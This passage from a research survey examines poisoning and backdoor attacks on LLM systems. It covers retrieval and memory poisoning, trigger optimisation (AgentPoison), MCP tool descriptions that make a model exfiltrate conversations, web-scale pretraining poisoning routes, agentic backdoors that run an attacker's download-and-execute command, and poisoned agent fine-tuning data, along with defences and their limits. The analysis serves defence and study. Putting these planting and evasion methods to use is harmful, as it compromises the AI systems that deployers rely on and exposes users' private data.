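Few researchers have tried to stop poisoning in the knowledge base before anyone asks a question, though that is the obvious place to do it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies published up to April 2026 and counted 42 attacks that work mainly by corrupting the stored material, but only four defences that work mainly at the same point, for example by checking who contributed a document. Most defences act after the search. Nearly half of the 64 attack papers described attacks on more than a fixed list of questions, for instance on any future question about a company, but only two of the 56 defence papers addressed such attacks.

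The imbalance may exist partly because a false passage contains little that a screening program can detect. Some filters look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, which catches strings of random characters. They work poorly on poisoned passages because a model usually wrote them, and the prose may be more fluent than that of a genuine web page. After a search, by contrast, the defender has a particular question and a short list of documents to compare.

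*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) places three filters between the search and the model. The search returns 50 documents. A clustering filter uses a second encoder to sort them into three groups by meaning and keeps the largest. A wording filter discards any document whose opening nearly repeats the question, as PoisonedRAG's documents do. An optional consistency filter has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge, then removes documents that contradict this answer without evidence of a real change.

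With only the clustering and wording filters on, PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 67 to 3 percent on Natural Questions, from 87 to 14 percent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 4 percent on MS-MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the wording filter, which alone lowered the Natural Questions rate to 4 percent.

An attacker who knows about the wording filter can paraphrase the question instead of copying it. When the researchers did this on Natural Questions, the search still returned almost all of the planted documents, and the wording filter removed almost none. The attack succeeded 45 percent of the time without a defence and 32 percent with the two fast filters. The consistency filter reduced this to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds to each question. TRIS also needs a long list of documents. When the search returned only five, the ordinary attack succeeded 85 to 93 percent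 of the time despite the filters.

ShieldRAG, the defence that Wei and colleagues propose, first drops retrieved documents that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many, and has the model produce a separate answer from each one that remains. It then searches again for evidence about each answer, leaving out the documents it has already used. Finally, the model weighs the new evidence together with what it learned in training. To test the defence, the researchers planted five documents per question, written with a mix of three attack methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, ShieldRAG reduced attack success from 88 to 14 percent on HotpotQA and from 64 to 5 percent on Natural Questions. It makes about nine model calls per question and takes nearly five times as long as an undefended system.

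Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker on HotpotQA. GPT-4o rewrote the planted documents up to ten times per question, with access to the word-overlap filter's score for each version, and the success rate rose from 20 to 27 percent. The increase is modest, but the attacker adapted only to the first stage. They did not test stronger attackers, which could watch the system's final answers or plant extra documents for the second search to find. Even before the attacker adapted, the second search returned at least one poisoned document for 56 percent of questions.

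Bin Munir and colleagues likewise do not test their strongest attackers, who know which second encoder the clustering filter uses or what the filters' thresholds are. Both defences have therefore been tested against adaptive attackers, but only ones who adapt to part of the system.

Both also benefit from the model's own knowledge, which helps in tests about public facts, but no model knows a small supplier's bank details. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training, the consistency filter returned no verdict on any of them. The other two filters still removed all 30 planted documents, but paraphrasing gets past the wording filter. For private facts, a firm may do better to restrict who can edit the supplier file and record every change than to rely on a filter that checks whether the text is true.

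### Poison that waits for a trigger

A PoisonedRAG document affects anyone who asks the question the attacker chose, so an employee who checks the answer can discover the attack. If the attacker adds a trigger, the same question gets a normal answer unless the request also contains a certain word or phrase.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) attacks agents that look up records of similar past tasks and use them as examples. Each poisoned record pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful action. For an agent that plans a car's movements, the action is a sudden stop.

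Most of the work goes into finding the trigger. If requests with the trigger have vectors close to those of ordinary requests, the search will return honest records too, and may return poison to users who never typed the trigger. The researchers therefore looked for a trigger that moves any request containing it into an empty region, where the only nearby records are the poisoned ones. In simplified form, their method minimizes

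−(average distance from triggered requests to clusters of normal ones) + λ × (average distance from triggered requests to their own midpoint)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part moves triggered requests away from normal ones, and the second packs them together so that a few poisoned records can serve them all. The trigger must also make the harmful action likely and fit the surrounding text. This method requires the encoder's parameters, but triggers found with one encoder often worked with others.

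The researchers tested three agents, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 as the models and two kinds of encoder. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and encoder. Retrieval counts as successful only if every record the search returns is poisoned.

| Agent | Poisoned records | Retrieval success (%) | Final harm (%) | Change in normal accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of 23,000 | 81.2 | 57.5 | −0.4 |
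| Question answering | 4 of 10,000 | 63.8 | 68.5 | −1.8 |
| Health records | 2 of 700 | 98.4 | 61.6 | +2.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80 percent, but this is the retrieval rate. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6 percent of cases on average. The abstract also reports a poisoned share below 0.1 percent, which is correct for the first two agents but not for the health-records agent, where the share was nearly 0.3 percent.

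Even 62.6 percent may overstate what the poison caused. With Llama 3 and one encoder, the health-records agent took the planted action in only 7.7 percent of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the researchers recorded the final harm in 68.9 percent of all cases. Much of that harm must have had another cause, perhaps the agent's mistakes, since it completed only about a third of its tasks correctly without any attack.

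The attack had little effect on normal use. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74 percent. Their detailed results range from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 3.3, with almost no change on average. An operator who watches only the agent's ordinary performance would probably not notice the attack.

They also tried two defences with GPT-3.5. A filter for improbable text reduced the final harm from 56.8 to 47.2 percent for the driving agent, and rephrasing each request reduced it to 50.0 percent. Neither defence reduced it for the question-answering agent.

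The main practical obstacle is getting the trigger into a request. An innocent user is unlikely to type an optimized phrase by chance, so the attacker must be a user or control some text that becomes part of the request. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks that relax this requirement. BadRAG uses naturally occurring topics or expressions as triggers, and AIP hides the trigger in a reusable prompt that people may copy.

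### A tool description with a condition in it

AgentPoison's records can do harm only after a search engine retrieves them, but the host normally adds a tool description to the context as soon as the tool's server connects. The description can include an instruction for the model to wait for a certain event.

*How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, an April 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated an attack triggered by a chosen phrase. A user connects a malicious Model Context Protocol server whose tool appears to offer a routine service. The tool's description instructs the model to send the tool the whole conversation once the phrase appears. The demonstration used a common polite phrase that a user would soon type. Until then, the conversation continues as normal. The server's operator then receives every earlier message, including any passwords or business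 plans the user has mentioned.

A trigger can also limit an attack to conversations that contain valuable data. Trail of Bits suggests that the tool description could include an instruction to look for text in the format of a bank account number or an access key. The post gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often current models would comply.

The demonstration's description was long and full of insistent orders, which a careful reader would notice. Subtler wording can still influence which tool a model chooses. In *MPMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a paid tool compete with others that did the same job, such as fetching a weather forecast. Adding a boast to the tool's name or description made the model choose it every time in most of their tests, which covered eight servers and five models. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions as advertising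 and select the least suspicious versions, which remained effective and were harder to spot. The planted wording matters only when a user needs that kind of tool, and it may contain no orders at all. An unfair commercial advantage is less serious than data theft, but an attacker could use the same method to attract requests to a tool that steals data.

### When an approved description changes

Reading a tool's description before approving it helps only if the description stays the same, and the server's operator can change it. Suppose the accounting firm approves a currency converter in March. In June, the operator adds an instruction to include the supplier's bank details whenever an invoice is in euros. If the host does not compare the new description with the old one, the instruction enters the model's context under the March approval. The same could happen if an attacker took over an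 honest operator's server.

Trail of Bits recommends alerting users or administrators when a server adds a tool or changes a description. The host can detect changes by pinning the description, which means storing the approved text, or a short digital fingerprint of it, and comparing it with each new version. The host should also pin the tool's name and input schema, because the model reads those too.

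A publisher signs a description by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The host uses this code to check that the description came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. The table assumes that descriptions are signed or pinned but the tool's code is not.

| Event | Does pinning catch it? | Does signing catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds a malicious sentence after approval | Yes | No, because the publisher signs the new text |
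| An outsider alters the description before the first approval | No | Yes |
| An outsider alters it after approval | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker steals the publisher's key and changes an approved description | Yes | No |
| The description was malicious when the user approved it | No | No, if the publisher wrote it |
| The tool behaves differently but keeps its description | No | No |

The last row shows a serious gap. As Wang and colleagues point out, the host and the model receive a tool's name and description but not the program behind them. A converter with an unchanged description could start recording every invoice it receives, or return results that contain instructions. Pinning also produces an alert for every legitimate update, and a user who approves each change without reading it gains little protection.

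### Whether this is a backdoor, and how to remove it

Neither AgentPoison nor the Trail of Bits demonstration changes the model's weights, but Chen and colleagues still call AgentPoison a backdoor. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "test-time" backdoors, which rely on planted documents, from "training-time" backdoors, which change the search encoder or the language model. Someone who can only send requests and read the answers may be unable to tell them apart, because with either kind the system behaves normally until the trigger appears.

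The backdoor is best described as part of the system rather than the model. The term fits a PoisonedRAG document less well, because the document's only trigger is the question it falsely answers. Replacing the model would leave a poisoned knowledge base or tool description in place, and the new model might respond to it in the same way. Deleting the poisoned text removes the backdoor without retraining, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights remains after the poisoned training data is deleted.

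The defender can also read the text, which is easier than interpreting billions of parameters. An agent may have only a few dozen tool descriptions, and a person could check them all for conditions unrelated to the tool's job. Nobody can read millions of documents that way, but a search of their vectors might find AgentPoison's records, because the attack is designed to place them in a small, tight group far from all the others. Chen and colleagues did not test such a search, and it would be less useful against an attacker who planted only one record.

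If the host kept a log of the documents and tool descriptions in the context, an investigator can work backwards from a suspicious answer or action. Tran and colleagues describe "traceback" defences, which are meant to identify the source that caused a bad answer. These can find poison that looked harmless on its own, but only after someone notices the damage and while the log still exists.

The administrator then needs to remove the original document, its entry in the search index, any cached text and any memories that an agent saved after reading it. Tran and colleagues cite an experiment in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that a user had supposedly deleted. A poisoned file could persist in the same way if the search system kept its own copy.

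## A trigger planted in pretraining text that makes an agent run a command

Poison in pretraining data is harder to undo than poison in a knowledge base, because it changes the model's weights. An attacker can plant it by getting text onto web pages that the developer will later collect, without access to the developer's systems.

### How outsiders get text into training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The first is to buy expired domains that a dataset lists, which lets the buyer control what later downloaders receive from them. The researchers examined ten datasets that list the web addresses of images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large ones, which was often enough in earlier attacks on image models. One dataset was already vulnerable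 when it was released, because some of its domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect. The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset, logged the requests for six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The second way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot that developers train on. Wikipedia makes these snapshots twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. From past editing records, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95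 to 25.3 percent. Limits on how fast one person can edit would lower these figures in practice.

They looked for signs that anyone had used the first method and found none. To defend against it, they propose publishing a digital fingerprint of each item so that the downloader can reject anything that has changed. This also rejects harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that moderators' corrections can be included. These defences don't work for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most pretraining text, because it has no trusted original to compare with and nobody moderates the whole web.

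An attacker can also reach Common Crawl through pages that accept public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages sampled from the archive. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the result through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The program that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

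0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus must try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, provided that every site published them. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate does not account for spam filters and moderators.

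### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoned text in the corpus works only if it changes the finished model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poison written as invented chats. They then trained the models into chatbots on clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the models produce gibberish after a trigger, another made them repeat the user's private prompt after a trigger, and the third made them favour one product or false fact over another. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off safety training, did not survive. The gibberish attack lasted even when poison made up 0.001 percent of the tokens.

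A tenth of a percent of an 11-trillion-token corpus is 11 billion tokens. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the corpus, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more data, so the standard amount was 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. Some of the smaller models received half or double the standard amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a long run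 of random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and text was already visibly damaged at an increase of 50. The attack worked on both the 600-million-parameter model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up only 0.00016 percent.

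The researchers chose gibberish because it gave them a clear goal they could measure without further training. They also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to test a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on.

Neither behaviour resembles what an attacker would want from an agent. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In a small trial, they fine-tuned the German-switching model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer would have to know about the backdoor to design it. Anthropic said it was unclear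 whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus, since someone who can guarantee that one page is included can make that page longer.

### From gibberish to a command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether pretraining poison could make an agent take a harmful action. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then used only clean data to train each model to turn a user's request into a terminal command. This training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with automatic checks.

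The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it immediately. The model only has to learn one fixed command, but the attacker can replace the script at any time. The attacker could therefore plant the poison before training begins and decide years later whether the script steals or deletes files.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One is a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other is any file path that contains the name of a certain AI company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so an employee could set off the backdoor with an ordinary request, without any further action by the attacker. The backdoor also responds to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload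 for 92.0 percent of requests with new paths, compared with 92.2 percent for paths from those documents.

### Showing a behaviour and stating a rule

Earlier pretraining attacks mostly used demonstrations, invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. The attacker does not know what format the developer will use to mark the turns of a conversation, so the researchers spread the demonstrations over 32 public formats and left out the one they would later use themselves.

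Hu and colleagues compared these with "declarations", which state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a forum answer, a manual page or a list of software changes. In one example, a note about a routine repair mentions that a certain file path now sets off an installation step, and gives the command. The note contains no conversation with an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds of poison, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, so that the rule would appear in many settings.

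Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. When declarations made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of requests with the natural trigger, compared with 3.2 percent for demonstrations. With the rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5 percent for declarations and zero for demonstrations.

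The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which clean conversations later overwrite by teaching it to reply differently in similar settings. In their explanation, a declaration works more like a fact about how a computer system behaves, and clean examples of terminal use never contradict that fact. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The declarations also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may explain part of the difference.

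### Success in 32 tries and in one

The table gives success rates, in percent, for declarations at 0.1 percent poison after all post-training. The 32-try columns show the share of requests for which at least one of 32 answers contained the payload. The single-try columns show the share of all answers that contained it. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model size | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
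|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the figures for 32 tries because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent. But on a single request, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload about half the time with the natural trigger and less than 2% of the time with the rare string.

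Repeated tries also helped less than they would have if every request were equally vulnerable. If each try independently had a 1.8 percent chance of producing the payload, about 44 percent of requests with the rare string would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5 percent did, so the successes came from a small group of requests.

Results varied widely across the three training runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the single-try rate ranged from 37.2 to 61.8 percent with the natural trigger and from 0.2 to 4.0 percent with the rare string. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, it ranged from 1.5 to 25.7 percent. An attacker could not count on a particular result, because they cannot control how the developer's training run turns out.

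Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning, its first stage, made it succeed much more often. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, success in 32 tries was 30.2 percent after pretraining, 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests and returns commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, and the planted rule could then take effect.

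The researchers did not run the commands. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the payload. In a sample, a judge model rated 98.5 percent of the commands for the natural trigger and 93.7 percent for the rare string as ones that would work. The experiment therefore measures how often the model proposes the attack. A host that asked for confirmation or blocked unknown downloads would stop some of these commands.

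### Normal behaviour without the trigger

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After post-training, none of the poisoned models produced the payload on a standard set of 300 terminal requests. When the trigger was removed from the requests in the rare-string test, the payload appeared in at most 0.06 percent of answers. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger.

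Poisoning barely changed benchmark scores. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent over five general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. On terminal tasks, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model. They matched the whole reference command 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean model.

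These checks don't separate the effect of the natural trigger from the effect of the task. The requests with company paths all asked the agent to set something up, and one published example asks it to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is close to what such a user wants. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 percent therefore probably comes from the task.

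Hu and colleagues also don't report testing the same setup requests with another company's path. The clean models' results show that the poison caused the attacks, but without such a test we can't tell how precisely the backdoor depends on the company's name. If other setup requests also triggered it, it would reach more victims but be easier to discover.

### How much poison the attacks needed

The main experiments by Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison, a tenth of a percent of 100 billion. That is about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, mostly in single training runs.

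| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly: gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Success after pretraining |
| Hu: natural trigger, 4 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | No success |
| Hu: rare string, 4 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 tries, 0.07% in one |
| Hu: rare string, 4 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% in 32 tries, 0.04% in one |
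| Hu: rare string, 4 billion, average of three runs | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% in 32 tries, 1.8% in one |

Comparing Hu's experiments with Souly's by document count is misleading, because Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu's only about 200. Hu and colleagues made five attempts with 250 documents, using different model sizes and triggers, and none produced the payload. But those documents contained only about an eighth as much text as Souly's 250. Hu's run with 2,500 documents and 500,000 tokens is the closest match to Souly's experiment.

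In that run, the finished agent produced the payload in 0.07 percent of single tries, or about one in 1,400. The backdoor survived, but an attacker could do little with it unless the agent encountered the trigger very often. A similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models. Running a command is a harder behaviour and may need more poison, or post-training may have weakened the backdoor. The two studies differ in both the target behaviour and post-training, so comparing them does not distinguish between these explanations.

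The larger amounts would also be much harder to plant. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 370 million pages to get half a million poisoned pages into a corpus, compared with roughly 190,000 to get 250 in.

### A fixed count or a fixed share

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly's models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on amounts of clean data ranging from half to double the standard, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Across all model sizes, the number needed stayed about the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

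Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the phrase. With a natural trigger, such as the company's file paths, a large corpus may contain many documents that mention the trigger without a malicious command. More clean data could then weaken the backdoor, and the share of poison would matter after all. No experiment so far has tested this by adding clean text while keeping the amount of natural-trigger poison fixed.

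The smaller runs by Hu and colleagues don't settle the question for the rare string either. With 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the payload for 20.8 percent of requests in 32 tries. With the same number in 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model gave it for only 0.8 percent. If only the count mattered, these results should be similar, but the 2.5-fold difference in the poisoned share hardly explains a 26-fold difference either. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had also averaged only 4.0 percent in the main experiment, with ten times as much poison. We can infer little about the effect of the amount from single runs that vary this much.

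The poisoned share of the training data does seem to matter for damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse models become at predicting clean text and reports that this damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. It does not measure backdoors, and an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor would try to avoid such damage. A developer's corpus can therefore contain enough poisoned documents for a backdoor even when the poisoned share is too small to affect general quality.

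### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attack became more successful with every increase in model size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so only size varied, whereas a frontier model would also be trained on far more clean text. Keeping the poison at 0.1 percent of an 11-trillion-token corpus would take about 55 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used, while the 100 million poisoned tokens from the experiment would make up only 0.0009 percent of that corpus. The forecast for frontier models therefore depends on whether the attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned documents or by their share of the corpus, which is still unresolved.

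Graf and colleagues found an opposite trend, in which larger models retained less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over its competitor, using poison that resembled web comments. At 0.1 percent poison, the preference shifted by 18.6 points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest but only 2.6 in the largest. The poison consisted of questions and answers, closer to Hu's demonstrations than to declarations, and it had no trigger. Fine-tuning may change a general preference more easily than a rule that applies only in rare circumstances.

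Souly's results fall between these two. Models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned the gibberish backdoor, so greater size and more clean data gave no protection in that range. But the experiment ended before realistic post-training, so it doesn't show how model size affects whether the backdoor survives that stage, which is where Hu and Graf disagree.

The agents in Hu's experiment were also weak by the standards of 2026. The clean 4-billion-parameter model matched the reference command about one time in eight. A frontier agent would have had much more post-training, including training to resist malicious instructions, and might refuse to download an unknown script or warn the user. But it might also be better at finding reasons to follow a rule it had learned. Many developers now add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality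 data, and Hu and colleagues did not test its effect. There is good reason not to rely on size as a defence, but no one has yet measured how often this attack would work on a frontier model.

### Filtering the corpus

A filter can prevent an attack without catching every poisoned document. Souly's attack worked with 250 documents but failed with 100, so removing 60 percent of the 250 would probably have prevented it. But an attacker can plant more documents. If a filter catches 90 percent, planting 2,500 still leaves 250 in the corpus.

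Existing quality filters remove most poisoned pages, but only because they remove most pages with comments, poisoned or not. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with the original comments.

Poison written as gibberish should be easier to remove than poison written as prose. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the poison from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in attacks on a model's beliefs. A declaration is also a claim written in prose, so rewriting may preserve it too. Hu and colleagues did not test rewriting or any other filter on their poison. They added it to an already filtered corpus, so their results apply only to poisoned documents that get past filtering.

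Filters that look for improbable text may help the attacker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests one on fine-tuning data in which 5 percent of the examples were poisoned. The filter, set to wrongly flag fewer than 5 percent of clean examples, caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned ones in one dataset and none in two others, because the poison was more fluent than the clean text. A filter for unusually fluent examples might have worked better on those two datasets, but in a pretraining corpus it would also discard much of the best writing.

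Hu and colleagues argue that declarations are hard to filter because they have no chat format and, with the natural trigger, no strange string. But their documents all contain the same kind of command with the same web address. Half a million documents that recommend running a script from one obscure address would stand out in a count of addresses. 2,500 documents would be easier to miss among honest installation guides, many of which also repeat a command. Once an investigator finds one poisoned document, though, searching for its address should find the rest. An attacker could use several addresses to make this harder, but the training data would then contain fewer examples of each.

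A developer can also filter by source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to find newly added text. Websites could help by requiring accounts and limiting how quickly people post. These measures do not require anyone to recognize the poisoned text, but they would discard many useful discussions and would not stop an attacker who publishes on an ordinary website or buys an old domain.

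Some poisoned text may not contain the behaviour it plants. Souly and colleagues describe an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give a certain response to a certain prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in the corpus, so a search for suspicious commands would find nothing.

If poison gets through, the developer may have to pretrain the model again, and the backdoor is hard to find in the finished weights if the trigger is unknown. But the payload in Hu's experiment still has to pass through the host as a command. A rule against running scripts from unapproved addresses would block it with either trigger, even if the developer never learned that the corpus was poisoned.

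## Backdoors planted while a model is trained as an agent

A hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor during the later training that turns a model into an agent. This training uses far less data than pretraining, where an attacker has to plant a great many documents, and its examples show the model which action to take in which situation.

### Why agents learn from other agents

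A developer who wants an agent to handle refunds needs thousands of examples of refunds handled well, and these are expensive for people to produce. Many developers instead give the tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and record what it does. They then fine-tune a smaller and cheaper model, the student, on the records. Each record alternates between the teacher's inputs, such as web pages or tool results, and its actions. The student learns to predict each action from everything before it in the record.

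This gives an attacker three ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker who supplies records can include some in which a trigger appears and a harmful tool call follows. An attacker who controls a website or tool that the teacher uses can mislead the teacher into making the harmful call itself, without altering the training data directly. An attacker can also publish a model that already has a backdoor, since most developers start from a model that somebody else trained.

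In *Malice in Agentland* (October 2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested all three on two benchmarks. In tau-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools, and in WebArena it operates websites. The payload was always a tool call that sends private information, such as a customer's details or the user's goal, to the attacker's server. An attack counted as a success only if the agent made that call with the attacker's address.

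| Route | Benchmark | Poison in the developer's data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | tau-Bench | 100 records (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Altered records | WebArena | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Misled teacher | tau-Bench | 200 records (5%) | 100% |
| Misled teacher | WebArena | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |
| Backdoored base model | tau-Bench | None | Above 90% |
| Backdoored base model | WebArena | None | 100% |

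### Altering the records

The researchers had a model with 72 billion parameters attempt 500 shop tasks ten times each and kept the records of about 4,000 successful attempts. They added poisoned records and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, on the mixture. With 40 poisoned records, the fine-tuned model never made the harmful call. With 80, it did so in 1 percent of tasks, and with 100, in 97.1 percent.

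The threshold probably varies with the model and the trigger, so an attacker can't rely on that exact number. With 200 poisoned records, attacks succeeded 99.7 percent of the time on student models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47.0 percent of the time on one with 3 billion. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's wording. In the web tests, the trigger was text in a page element that human visitors cannot see. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 98.2 percent of the time when the trigger read like an ordinary accessibility label, but only 8.4 percent of the time when it was a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. Even at a 25 percent poisoning rate, the random-looking trigger succeeded only 59.0 percent of the time. An attacker therefore has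 good reason to avoid gibberish, which a filter for improbable text would catch.

The poisoned students completed about as many normal tasks as cleanly trained ones.

### Misleading the teacher

Boisvert and colleagues call the second route environment poisoning. In the shop version, the attacker controls a tool that appears to log conversations for compliance. The tool's results contain an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside server. The teacher follows the instruction, and the record of this goes into the student's training data, so what would have been a single prompt injection becomes learned behavior in the student.

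In the web version, the poisoned examples also had to pass the developer's own quality control. One copy of Llama 3.1 70B explored websites, a second described the goal that the first copy's steps seemed to serve, and a third kept only the records that made sense for that goal. Still, 1,242 poisoned examples ended up in a set of 54,000.

The researchers then tested the student with the same injected text that had misled the teacher, and they acknowledge the objection that this is only prompt injection. Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which the student obeyed the text from 17 to 100 percent for shop tasks and from 41 to 91.7 percent for web tasks. But a student fine-tuned on clean records would have been a better comparison than the student before fine-tuning, because learning to use tools may itself make a model more likely to follow instructions that mention a tool.

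The same caution applies to the claim that the poisoned data looks beneficial. The student's success rate on shop tasks rose from 22.6 to 43.8 percent, which would please a developer, but clean records would presumably have helped about as much.

### Starting from a backdoored model

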